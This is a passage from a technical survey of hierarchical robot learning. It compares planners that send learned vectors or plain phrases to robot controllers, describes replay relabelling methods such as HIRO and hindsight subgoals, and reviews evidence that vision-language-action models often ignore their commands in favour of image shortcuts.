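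CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm at a desk carries out five instructions in a row. Given instructions worded in ways it had not met in training, the system completed the first in 73.6% of runs and all five in 9.9%. A controller of the same design that received the instructions through CLIP completed the first in 65.2% and all five in 6.1%. Much of this gain may come from the language model's better grasp of unusual wording. A closer comparison used block-pushing tasks and a second language model, fine-tuned to write exactly the phrases its controller expected. On tasks that required reasoning about which block to push, this model did as well as correct phrases supplied directly, and the vector did as well or slightly better. On long sorting tasks, the vector did better than phrases. Each of these pushes can be described in one sentence, and the third loss ties the vector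 to such sentences, so the experiments hardly test the argument from dancing.

### Three designs from 2026

Later systems put more information into the vector. The controller in *CoT-WAM*, by Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), is a world action model, which learns to predict future images as well as actions. The planner is a vision-language model with eight extra learnable tokens added to its input. As the planner processes the scene and the instruction, these tokens collect information from both. The controller receives their final vectors instead of the instruction.

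Training has two stages. With *T*, *G*, *V* and *A* for the errors in text, goal image, video and actions, and *w* for the weights, the two stages minimise

$$L_1 = w_1 T + w_2 G + w_3 V,\qquad L_2 = G + V + A$$

For the text loss, the planner has to write out the task or the next subtask using only the eight vectors, because a mask hides the image and the instruction. For the goal loss, the controller has to predict from those vectors what the camera will see at the end of the current stretch of movement. The second stage freezes the planner and teaches the controller to act, so the action loss never trains the planner, although the architecture would allow it. When Zhang and colleagues trained everything together instead, the results were slightly worse.

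They tested each part on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the camera, lighting, wording and layout:

| Version | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.00% | 78.60% |
| Everything trained in one stage | 98.50% | 76.10% |
| No text loss | 98.45% | 76.70% |
| No goal-image loss in the first stage | 98.50% | 73.85% |
| No goal-image prediction at all | 97.80% | 73.65% |
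| Fixed text embedding in place of the planner | 98.00% | 68.65% |
| Original controller, Fast-WAM | 97.60% | 51.50% |

LIBERO is too easy a benchmark to separate these versions, since a difference of half a percentage point is only ten trials out of 2,000. On LIBERO-Plus, the full system beats the original controller by 27 points. Replacing the planner with a fixed text embedding still gives a 17-point gain, so the planner's vectors account for the other 10.

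Zhang and colleagues also compared their system with planners that send phrases, using household tasks made up of several subtasks. Their system completed 20.4% of tasks of familiar types and 25.4% of unfamiliar ones. Fast-WAM completed 0.8% and 0.2% when a vision-language planner sent it subtask phrases, and 5.6% and 2.7% when a scheduler chose the phrases using the simulator's hidden state. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for learning planning and execution together. However, their controller was also better at single skills (29.6% against 16.5%), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing phrases with vectors.

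*CAC-VLA*, by Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026), uses a code that describes movement. An encoder compresses the next ten actions in a recording into a short series of vectors, ordered from coarse to fine, and the planner learns to predict them from the image and the instruction. The loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, where the second term measures the planner's error in predicting the code. Inside each layer of the controller, the state $x$ becomes

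$$x' = x + g\odot u$$

where $u$ is what the controller retrieves from the code and $g$ is a learned gate with values between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each component of $u$ counts. The influence of the code was generally strong while the arm moved through free space and weaker when it touched objects, where the controller has to respond to small errors in contact.

In training, the controller receives the true code, computed from future actions, but at run time it receives the planner's prediction. The action loss therefore cannot pass through the code to correct the planner, and the controller is not trained on the planner's mistakes. On LIBERO-Plus, success fell from 90.4% when the code covered ten actions to 88.4% with 20 and 87.7% with 30. Xiong and colleagues suggest that codes covering more actions contained noisier or less relevant information.

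The action loss does train the plan in *PearlVLA*, by Yang and Shan (2026), which revises a set of plan vectors before the controller sees them. A small network turns the current plan into a 16-number code. A frozen world model then predicts, in terms of visual features, what the cameras would show 16 frames later, and another network uses the prediction to edit the plan. After three rounds, the controller receives the result. The training loss is

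$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{host}}\,\ell_{\text{host}}+\lambda_{\text{init}}\,\text{MSE}(c_0,c^{*})+\lambda_{\text{ref}}\,\text{MSE}(c_{K+1},c^{*})$$

Here $\ell_{\text{host}}$ is the controller's action loss, $c_0$ and $c_{K+1}$ are the codes before and after $K$ rounds of revision, and $c^{*}$ is the code for the change that followed in the recording. On LIBERO, direct control without revision succeeded in 96.8% of trials. Three rounds that reused a single prediction reached 97.9%, and three rounds with a fresh prediction each time reached 98.5%. Five rounds gave 98.4%. The three rounds raised the time per decision from 157 to 199 milliseconds.

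### Whether the vector's content matters

These ablations establish that systems trained with the vectors usually score a little higher, but they are weaker evidence that the controller acts on the information in a particular vector. The most direct evidence is from Xiong and colleagues, who kept the planner's training on the code but stopped the controller from using it. Success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 90.43% to 87.95%. The controller could still see the image and the instruction, which were enough for nearly all of its successes. Yang and Shan's comparison between fresh and reused predictions concerns how the planner forms its plan, before the controller receives it.

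In Zhang and colleagues' system the controller doesn't receive the instruction, so the vectors must at least identify the task. The system succeeded 99.4% of the time on the part of LIBERO that keeps the same scene and changes the goal, which it could hardly do if the vectors carried no information. This result doesn't show whether the controller also uses finer content, such as the side from which to approach a cup. A fixed embedding of the task's text reached 98.0% on LIBERO as a whole, so doing well on the benchmark requires little beyond knowing which task to do.

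The direct test would be to swap in the vector from a different plan and change nothing else. None of the main experiments on Latent Codes as Bridges or the three 2026 systems does this. When Xie and colleagues erased their planner's waypoints, success barely changed, which suggests that a controller can succeed without following its plan. LIBERO would be a poor place to try the swap. Chen and colleagues point out that its recordings contain little variety in how the arm does each task, and that starting positions hardly change. If a controller has learned only one way to do a task, changing the vector can't make it use another.

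There is better evidence that legible commands affect what the controller does. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, changing the style of command produced movements that subtask phrases could not, so the content of the commands clearly affected behaviour.

### Reading, correcting and replacing

The argument for learned vectors is that they can carry details nobody has named and that training can adapt the planner and controller to each other. The first claim is plausible, but testing it requires tasks that people find hard to describe, and most of the benchmarks consist of picking things up and putting them somewhere. The results so far support the second claim only weakly, since Zhang and colleagues did better with the planner frozen and Xiong and colleagues keep the action loss from passing back through the code.

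Legible commands make it easier to change planners. Chen and colleagues could use a person, a fine-tuned model or Gemini as the planner because all three can write "move left". A commercial model that returns only text cannot supply the internal vector that a latent-code controller needs. Even when researchers have full access to a new planner, they must train it to produce vectors in the right form. Yang and Shan had to build a different method to extract the initial plan from each of the two robot models they used.

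Some researchers have tried to make the vector readable. Zhang and colleagues decoded text from their planner's vectors in three household tasks, and the text matched valid next steps. A supervisor can check this text, but the controller may rely on other information in the same vectors. The language model in Latent Codes as Bridges can write a sentence about the intended action before the ACT token. The controller receives only the vector, so the vector could be wrong even when the sentence is right.

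Plain phrases can also mislead a reader. Every command in the log of the screw task looks sensible, and a reader can tell only from the camera images that the controller picked up corn when told to "grasp the screw". A person who notices this can type "move up and left" and see whether it helps, whereas correcting a latent code by hand would require knowing which numbers to change.

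## Commands the controller cannot carry out

In the screw task, the planner sent "grasp the screw" four times to a controller that could not recognise a screw. A planner trained with reinforcement learning can learn from such failures, because a command that achieves nothing earns no reward. But the controller is usually learning at the same time, so the planner has to learn what its commands do while their effects are changing. A command that fails early in training may work well later.

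### Old records and a new controller

The problem is worst for methods that store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it many times, which saves much robot time. This especially helps planners, which make only one decision every *c* steps. Each of the planner's records contains the starting state, the goal it sent, the reward over the next *c* steps and the state at the end of those steps.

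A planner's record of a goal and the resulting movement can become outdated as soon as the controller changes. For example, if the controller moved +2 when given the goal +5, it may respond differently to the same goal after further training. A single-level learner's records of its actions stay accurate because the same push always moves the same block in the same way.

HIRO, the method that Nachum and colleagues used for their block-pushing ant, repairs an old record by changing the goal in it. Its goals are displacements, so as the robot moves, a fixed rule updates the goal to keep the target in the same place:

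$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

A robot that receives the goal +5 and moves 1 then has the goal +4. After *c* steps, HIRO stores every state, goal, action and reward from those steps.

When the planner later trains on this record, HIRO looks for the goal $\tilde g$ under which today's controller would most likely have taken the recorded actions. It scores each candidate by

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i-\mu_{\text{lo}}(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2$$

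where $a_i$ is a recorded action and $\mu_{\text{lo}}(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is the action that today's controller would choose in the same state. There are ten candidates: the original goal, the displacement the robot achieved, and eight random draws centred on that displacement. The candidate with the highest score replaces the original goal in the record.

Suppose a robot on a line starts at 0 and the planner sends +5. An early version of the controller moves 1 at each step, so after two steps the robot stands at 2. Since then, training has changed the controller, which now covers half the remaining distance at each step. Here are four of the ten candidates:

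| Candidate goal | Today's actions at the recorded positions 0 and 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +5, the original | 2.5 and 2 | −1.625 |
| +3.5, a random draw | 1.75 and 1.25 | −0.313 |
| +2.4, a random draw | 1.2 and 0.7 | −0.065 |
| +2, the distance covered | 1 and 0.5 | −0.125 |

If none of the other six does better, HIRO stores the record as "+2.4 led to 2". This is nearly true of today's controller, which would reach 1.8 if given +2.4. The original record would now be badly wrong, because today's controller would reach 3.75 if given +5.

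The planner gains a usable record, but the record no longer shows that it once sent +5 and the robot stopped three short. If the controller hasn't changed, the original goal tends to fit best, and the shortfall stays in the record. If goal codes are read as identifiers, the planner loses nothing when the shortfall is erased, since it only needs to know what each goal does now. An engineer who wants to know how often the controller reaches its goals needs the unedited log. The rule also assumes that some goal explains what happened. If the ant stumbled, and no goal would make the current controller move that way, HIRO still stores the best-fitting of its ten candidate goals, even though all ten fit poorly.

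Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original goal and weighting each record by how much more or less likely the current controller is to take the recorded actions. This gives the right answer on average, but the weight is a product of *c* ratios, one for each step. Over ten steps, ratios of ½ give a weight of about 0.001 and ratios of 2 give 1,024. A few records can therefore outweigh all the others, and the estimates varied too much to be useful.

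With relabelling, the ant reached the end of the corridor in 99% of trials, got past the movable block in 92% and crossed the chasm in 66%. Training without correction worked quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the block and the chasm.

A simpler solution is to train the controller first and then freeze it, so that the planner's records never go out of date. In tests by Nachum and colleagues, this beat HIRO on a simple task of gathering apples and avoiding bombs, which they took as a sign that their correction was "still not perfect". Freezing the controller did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks, where the controller needs different skills at different stages and must keep learning as the ant reaches new places.

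Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, identified one reason for the imperfection. HIRO compares actions at the recorded positions, but the current controller would soon reach different ones. In the example, a robot that received +2.4 would be at 1.2 after one step, not at 1. They used a learned model of the environment to predict where the current controller would take the robot, but this made little difference, possibly because the model's errors build up over several steps. They also found that relabelling fills the buffer with goals unlike any the planner had sent, which made training less stable.

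### Hindsight and subgoal tests

In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) edit the record in a different way. Their planner sends the controller a target state, or subgoal. If the subgoal is position 5 and the robot ends at 2, they replace the 5 in the record with 2, which they call a hindsight action. A perfect controller would have produced the same record if its subgoal had been 2, so the planner learns as if its controller were already perfect. What it learns about which sequences of positions lead to the final goal stays valid as the controller improves.

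The planner is trained as if the controller were perfect. Its reward therefore can't depend on the route the controller took between subgoals, because a perfect controller might have taken another one. The reward is −1 for each subgoal until the robot reaches the final goal, and 0 when it arrives.

Hindsight actions do not teach the planner about subgoals that are too far away, however. The controller has at most *H* actions to reach each subgoal, so every record describes a move that *H* actions can cover. The planner's value function, which estimates the future reward for each subgoal, also assigns values to subgoals much further away, and no record corrects those values. If one of them is high, the planner will choose a subgoal that the controller cannot reach. When Levy and colleagues trained with hindsight alone, the planners always learned to set unrealistic subgoals, and the estimated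 values of those subgoals were high.

The remedy is to test some of the subgoals. In the experiments, the planner tested 30% of them. During a test, the controller follows its current policy without the random variation it normally adds to explore. If it misses the subgoal within *H* actions, the planner receives an extra record with the original subgoal and a reward of −*H*, the lowest value that the value function can output. The discount for this record is 0, so later events cannot reduce the penalty.

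The effect of the tests depends on whether a controller can reach the subgoal. If no controller could reach it, the only records of it are penalties, and its value falls to −*H*. If the current controller can reach it, the tests have almost no effect. If a better controller could reach it but the current one cannot, its value settles between the hindsight estimate and the penalty.

For example, suppose *H* is 10, a direct route has a hindsight value of −3, and a safe detour has a value of −4. If penalties make up a tenth of the records for the first subgoal on the direct route, that subgoal's value is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−10) = −3.7, and the planner still chooses the direct route. If they make up a fifth, the value is −4.4 and the planner takes the detour. As the controller improves, fewer tests fail, and the planner can switch back to the direct route.

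The planner would learn little from penalties without hindsight, because an untrained controller misses nearly every subgoal and nearly every subgoal would look equally bad. Even with hindsight, penalising too many misses can hurt performance. Levy and colleagues tried penalising every miss, including those that occurred while the controller was adding random variation to its actions. Such variation causes more misses on distant subgoals, so the planner learned to choose "overly conservative" ones close by. It then needed longer chains of subgoals, and performance fell well below that of the standard method.

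With both kinds of record, three-level systems learned better than two-level ones, and both did better than a single-level learner, in every task tested. The two-level version also beat HIRO at balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and walking an ant to a target. However, Levy and colleagues also relabelled the final goals in their records, so their planner was trained on examples of success even when the robot had missed the real goal. HIRO didn't relabel final goals, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight actions.

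Wang and colleagues compared both styles of relabelling in the same system and found the opposite order in an ant maze. HIRO's style learned faster than hindsight, and both beat no relabelling. They argue that hindsight labels suit the old controller that produced the data. In the example of the robot on a line, the hindsight record is "asked for 2, reached 2", but today's controller would reach only 1.5 when asked for 2. The record will become true if the controller learns to reach its targets. HIRO's label is more accurate today but needs revising whenever the controller changes. Hindsight should therefore do best where the controller soon becomes reliable, though neither comparison tested this directly.

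### Planners and controllers trained apart

Many recent robot systems avoid the moving-target problem by training the planner and the controller separately on the same human recordings before joining them, but neither model's training includes the other's behaviour. Grislain and colleagues call the result a coupling mismatch. The planner may generate target images that suit the task but the controller cannot reach, and the controller was trained on images from human demonstrations, which differ from the planner's.

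The ORCHID method trains the planner and the controller on tasks they completed together. The planner is a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in many small steps. From the first camera image and the instruction, it generates a sequence of eight target images. For each target, the controller outputs eight actions. Both models first train on 150 human demonstrations for each of the 34 tasks in CALVIN, the simulated desk benchmark. The system then attempts the tasks itself, up to five times from each starting situation, and keeps a recording of the first success. From these recordings, the planner learns to generate images of scenes that actually occurred, and the controller learns the actions that the arm took. Each round adds the new recordings to the old ones and retrains both models from scratch.

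Like the method of Levy and colleagues, this method uses hindsight, replacing what the planner asked for with what the controller did. But it keeps only attempts that completed the task, which stops the planner from learning to request useless movements. It doesn't check whether the arm matched the planned images, so an attempt that succeeded by luck counts as much as one that followed the plan.

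After three rounds, the average number of instructions completed in a row, out of five, rose from 2.69 to 4.28. The share of runs that completed all five rose from 29.2% to 71.3%. A fourth round with longer training raised the average to 4.52. FLOWER, a VLA about twice the size and trained on far more data, averaged 4.35.

To find out which model's adaptation mattered, Grislain and colleagues trained a planner and a controller on the first round's successes alone, using the same amount of data as in the human set. They then tried all four pairings. The last column gives the distance between the final planned image and the image the arm reached, measured in the features of a vision model:

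| Planner's data | Controller's data | Instructions in a row | Final image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 2.69 | 9.37 |
| Own successes | Human | 2.45 | 8.60 |
| Human | Own successes | 2.86 | 8.95 |
| Own successes | Own successes | 2.89 | 8.01 |

The second row shows that reachability alone can be a misleading measure of fidelity. The old controller could match the adapted planner's images more closely, yet the pair completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues suggest that the old controller's ways of approaching and grasping objects suited human image sequences but not the new planner's. If so, the arm could match an image more closely while still holding the object badly.

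The ORCHID paper concludes that both models need to adapt, but in this test nearly all of the gain in task success came from adapting the controller. Adapting the planner as well raised the average by only 0.03 instructions. With the amount of data held equal, alignment raised the average by 0.20 in total, whereas adding the first round's recordings to the human ones raised it by 0.95. Much of ORCHID's improvement therefore seems to come from having more data, although the added recordings also show the two models working together.

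The adapted controller had specialised in its own planner's commands. With target images taken from human demonstrations instead, its success rate on single tasks was 87.6%, against 90.0% for the original controller. Anyone who replaces the planner later may therefore lose some of the benefit of adaptation.

### Rewarding predictable outcomes

Srivastava and Jerath (2026) argue in *S3* that relabelling treats only the symptoms of a changing controller. Their method, Stable Subgoal Selection, steers the planner towards subgoals with predictable outcomes. In their example, a robot can probably squeeze through a narrow doorway but will almost certainly reach a nearby junction in the hallway. Both are reachable, but the planner should tend to prefer the junction.

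S3 trains a separate network to predict where the robot will be *c* steps after it receives a given subgoal. The network outputs a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent "through the doorway" and "stuck in front of it" as two distinct outcomes, where a single average would put the robot inside the wall. The spread of the prediction is the total variance over all the coordinates of the state:

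$$\Psi(s_t,g_t)=\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t+c}\mid s_t,g_t)$$

If the robot gets through the doorway to +5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays at 0, the variance is 4. If the junction command takes it to +3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance is 0.25. If a locked door always stops the robot at 0, the variance is 0. The measure favours commands with consistent outcomes, whether or not the controller reaches the subgoal, so the planner has to learn from the task reward that walking up to locked doors is useless. The network can also be wrong, and the planner can exploit its errors.

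In the published algorithm, the planner's reward after each command is the environment's reward plus $\Phi_{\text{now}}-\Phi_{\text{previous}}$, where $\Phi=-\beta\Psi$ and β sets the strength of the penalty. An uncertain command therefore lowers the planner's reward by βΨ at first, but the planner gets the same amount back after its next command. With a discount of γ per decision, the net loss is only (1−γ)βΨ, or 1% of the penalty when γ is 0.99. Srivastava and Jerath say this design leaves the best policy unchanged, yet they also describe the planner's choices as "risk-averse". Both can be true if the penalty matters mainly during training, when it can keep the robot away from serious mistakes before the planner has learned their full consequences.

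The S3 experiments covered three ant tasks, with five runs of 5 million steps each. On the chasm task, where a badly placed block ruins the attempt, S3 succeeded in 37.4% of trials and HIRO in 5.9%. HRAC, an earlier method that S3 builds on and that limits the planner to nearby subgoals, never succeeded. On the block task, S3 succeeded in 18.6% of trials, HIRO in 13.4% and HRAC in 18.0%, but these gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. In the corridor, S3 and HRAC both reached about 83% and HIRO 79%. Predictability seems to help most when a small mistake can't be undone. Nachum and colleagues had reported 66% for HIRO on their version of the chasm task after twice as much training, so S3 may have done better there because it learns sooner, not because it reaches a higher final success rate.

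### The cost of caution

Suppose the table-clearing robot drops stemmed glasses half the time. A planner penalized for every failed command may learn to send only plates and mugs to the sink. Its commands then nearly always succeed, but the glasses stay on the table. The controller also stops practising with glasses, so it never gets good enough at handling them for the planner to try them again.

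A version of this loop appears in ORCHID. In a simpler test with three blocks and ten demonstrations per task, ten rounds of training raised average success from 15.6% to 72.6%. But stacking, which started near zero, did not improve, because the system needs successes to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 5%, and at a success rate of zero, extra attempts don't help.

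One defence is to keep trying commands that have failed before. When Levy and colleagues' planner is not testing a subgoal, it picks a subgoal at random 20% of the time. The controller then gets occasional practice at commands the planner has stopped giving, and the planner can learn if they now work. On a real robot handling real glasses, these random attempts could break some.

*Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether it could carry out upcoming pushes before its robot arm moves. A planner, which is not trained, searches for a path along which the arm can push an object, and a learned controller chooses where to push. If a check fails, the planner penalizes nearby paths and searches again. Over 6,600 simulated trials with 22 objects, the system succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 58.8%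 without the checks and feedback.

Checking the whole path instead of only the next push raised success from 49.8% to 73.1% in scenes with a path that looked promising but required an impossible push later on, but lowered it from 84.3% to 73.2% in ordinary cluttered scenes. The checks assume that every push will land exactly as intended, and over a long path that assumption led the system to reject routes the arm could have followed. Sometimes the system found no acceptable route and stopped.

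Yuan and colleagues penalize failed routes without forbidding them, so the planner can still choose one if the alternatives are worse. The penalties reset to zero at the start of each task, so a failed check doesn't affect later tasks.

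## Commands the controller ignores

The controller in the screw task could not recognise a screw. A controller can also fail when it has every skill a command requires, if it chooses its actions based on the camera image and does much the same thing whatever the command is. Most of the evidence comes from VLAs given short instructions by a person, but a planner's phrases enter a VLA through the same input.

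### How a command becomes redundant

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. Training adjusts the policy until it gives a high probability to the action in each recording, given the image and the command. Suppose there are four recordings:

| Episode | Image | Command | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glass on the left, plate on the right | "move the glass" | Reach left |
| 2 | Glass on the left, plate on the right | "move the glass" | Reach left |
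| 3 | Bowl on the left, mug on the right | "move the mug" | Reach right |
| 4 | Bowl on the left, mug on the right | "move the mug" | Reach right |

A policy that uses only the image can fit all four episodes perfectly by reaching left in the first scene and right in the second. A policy that finds the named object has the same training loss, so the data doesn't favour reading the command. The difference shows only when someone asks for the plate in the first scene and the image-only policy reaches for the glass.

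Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule. For an image *v*, a command ℓ and an action *a*,

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)\times\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

If every scene comes with only one command, the image $v$ determines the command $\ell$. Then $p(\ell\mid a,v)$ and $p(\ell\mid v)$ are both 1, and the policy reduces to $p(a\mid v)$, the distribution of actions that usually occur in such a scene.

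Now add a fifth episode, with the first scene, the command "move the plate" and a reach to the right. The best an image-only policy can do in that scene is to give left a probability of 2/3 and right 1/3. Its average loss over the five episodes is 0.55 bits, while a policy that reads the command still has a loss of zero. In general, the gap between the best policies of each kind is

$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

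where *H* measures uncertainty and *I* is the information that the command adds about the action once the image is known. The gap can't exceed the uncertainty about the command that remains after seeing the image. A lone exception also gives only a weak push. With twenty glass episodes and one plate episode in the first scene, the gap in that scene falls from 0.92 to 0.28 bits per episode, and the image-only policy still picks the right side 20 times in 21.

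Robot data favours images over commands in other ways too. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *APT* that a recording pairs hundreds of images and actions with one command, so a policy sees far more variety in images than in language. The command also takes up a few dozen of the policy's input tokens, while the images take up hundreds or thousands.

### Success without commands

Lian and colleagues tested how far a policy can get on images alone by training a VLA with the commands removed. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with commands. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, instead took finished models and removed the command only at test time. One of these was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The results on LIBERO's four sets of tasks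 were:

| LIBERO task set | Lian: trained with commands | Lian: trained without | Fang: π0.5 with commands | Fang: π0.5, command removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

In the Goal set, all the tasks share one arrangement of objects, so the image can't show which task to do, and both models fail without a command. In the other sets, the scene mostly reveals the task.

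Lian and colleagues' model never received commands, so its scores show that the benchmark barely requires them. Fang and colleagues' test shows that models trained with commands can often succeed without them, though the models differed widely. With empty commands, average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source VLA, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. An empty command is an unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the drop.

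An image-only policy can also do well in training and fail elsewhere. On two large sets of real recordings, Lian and colleagues' version without commands had an action loss of 0.13, not far from the full model's 0.08, but its success rate was close to zero in simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings.

### Asking for a different object

A stronger test keeps the same scene but gives a different command that the robot could carry out there. Fang and colleagues built such a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes. They recorded whether the gripper touched the object in the new command or the object from the scene's original task, and which of the two tasks the robot completed. In some episodes the gripper touched both objects.

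| Model | Touched requested object | Touched original object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Lack of skill explains only part of this. When Fang and colleagues removed the original object from the scene and repeated the same commands, the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0% (averaged over the three models), and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%.

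Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same fault in four recent models. After they changed the object in the command, the models still went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On real robots, π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

Yet these models do respond to language. Replacing the whole command with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the original tasks in the Object set from 98.2% to 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T, and it could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly. The new command therefore reached the network and could change its output, but it rarely determined which object the arm went for. Testing whether the robot obeys a command requires switching to another valid command, because replacing it with a random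 sentence can show only that the command has some influence.

Putting the planner and controller into one network does not guarantee that the motion will follow the plan either. In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) studied Galaxea G0.5, which writes a plan such as "reach for the door handle with the right gripper" and then produces the motion with the same weights. They edited the internal activity linked to the words "left" and "right". The plan switched sides in 88% of the cases where it named a side, but none of the 35 reaches switched arms. When they forced the other side into both the written plan and the marker that selects an arm, only 9% of reaches switched. The figure rose to 60% when they also replaced part of the network's memory with memory from a request that named the other hand. Much of the information that moved the arm had bypassed the plan. They tested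 only one model and decoded its motions without running them on a robot.

Some parts of a written plan may also affect a robot's actions more than others. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) cites an experiment on another model, DeepThinkVLA, in which corrupting the object names in the written reasoning affected the robot's actions, but corrupting the step order or spatial terms had little effect.

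### When the command overrides the image

The five episodes about glasses and plates also allow the opposite shortcut. Without using the image, a policy could learn that "glass" means left and that "mug" and "plate" mean right. This rule fits all five episodes but fails if someone moves the glass to the right.

The model GR00T N1.6 seems to have ignored colour words in a test from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). A robot had to pick one of two objects, one above the other, in layouts that combined familiar positions and colours in new ways. The model chose correctly 100% of the time when the command said "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time when it said "red" or "blue", although guessing would have scored 50%.

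A controller that ignores the command can't produce these scores. In a fixed layout, it would pick the upper object with the same probability under either command, so its two scores would add up to at most 100%. GR00T's scores add up to 200% for the position words but only 10% for the colour words. The colour scores are low because "red" had gone with a downward movement in training, and the arm still moved down when the red object was on top. Another model, Being-H0.5, favoured the upper object, scoring 100% for "top" and 30% for "bottom", which is closer to the image shortcut.

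Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two shortcuts in six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed. When they asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to where the original task's object stood. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, mostly went to where the requested object had stood in training. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 went for the original object. One possible explanation is that the original object sometimes stood in the requested object's usual place, so both shortcuts led to the same wrong object.

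Zhang and colleagues then moved the requested object. π0.5's internal attention, which controls what each part of the network reads from the others, followed the object to its new position, but the gripper closed on it in only 29 of 200 episodes. The command can reach the actions directly or through the image, where it helps to locate the named object. Blocking the route through the image reduced the count from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. π0.5 could therefore locate the object and sometimes used that information, but the direct route tended to send the arm toward the object's old position. With every object in its usual position and the direct route blocked, the arm still reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes.

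### Measuring the influence of a waypoint

The commands discussed so far mostly name an object. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes between what a command asks for and how to do it, and a waypoint plan mostly specifies how. Xie and colleagues tested such a plan in a system they built from π0.5. Each waypoint specifies an endpoint *q* for the arm, a gripper state and a duration. The controller also receives the camera images and the user's original instruction.

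Their controller generates actions from random noise ε, so its output varies even when its inputs stay the same. Endpoint sensitivity uses that variation as a yardstick:

$$S=\frac{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert\pi(q+\delta;\epsilon)-\pi(q;\epsilon)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert\pi(q;\epsilon')-\pi(q;\epsilon)\rVert}$$

The numerator is how much the actions change when the endpoint shifts by δ and the noise stays fixed. The denominator is how much they change when only the noise is redrawn. At 100%, shifting the endpoint by δ changes the actions as much as redrawing the noise.

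Plan utility is the drop in success when the endpoints are erased:

$$U=\mathrm{SR}(P)-\mathrm{SR}(\tilde P)$$

SR is the success rate, *P* is the planner's plan, and $\tilde P$ is the same plan with every endpoint set to the arm's position at the start of that movement. In the results for LIBERO's long tasks, image response is the change in the actions after a swap of the main camera image, relative to the first version:

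| Version | Endpoint sensitivity | Image response | Success | Success, endpoints erased | Plan utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint as extra input tokens | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Naive injection | 348% | 27% | 15% | 1% | 14 points |
| Repaired injection | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 88.8% | 7.4 points |

The first version's actions barely depended on the endpoint, but they did depend on the other inputs. Swapping the camera image changed the actions by 281% of the noise level, swapping the user's instruction changed them by 158%, and adding four steps to the waypoint's duration changed them by 19%. In training, the image and instruction had usually been enough to predict the movement, so the endpoint was redundant, like the command in the four-episode example.

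Naive injection feeds the displacement from the arm's current position *s* to the endpoint into every layer of the controller. The trouble is that, in the recordings,

$$q-s\approx\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i$$

The displacement is roughly the sum of the *d* actions the controller is learning to produce. If the endpoint is 12 cm away and the recorded movement takes 12 steps, the controller can fit the training data well by moving 1 cm per step, without using the camera. At run time, though, the endpoint comes from the planner and may be 2 cm off, and a controller that barely uses the image can't correct the error. Every failure of this version was a timeout.

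The repair keeps the new route but makes it less reliable as a source of answers. The controller turns noise into actions in stages, with *t* running from 1 down to 0, and a gate multiplies the endpoint signal by

$$g(t)=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{t-0.2}{0.3},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The gate is fully open in the early stages, which set the rough direction of the movement, and closed in the last stages, which settle the details. Xie and colleagues also add random noise to the endpoint during training but leave the recorded actions unchanged, so the endpoint is only approximate and the controller has to check it against the image. In 15% of training cases, they replace the endpoint with a learned blank. They make the same change in the original input tokens, because a clean copy there would reveal the endpoint.

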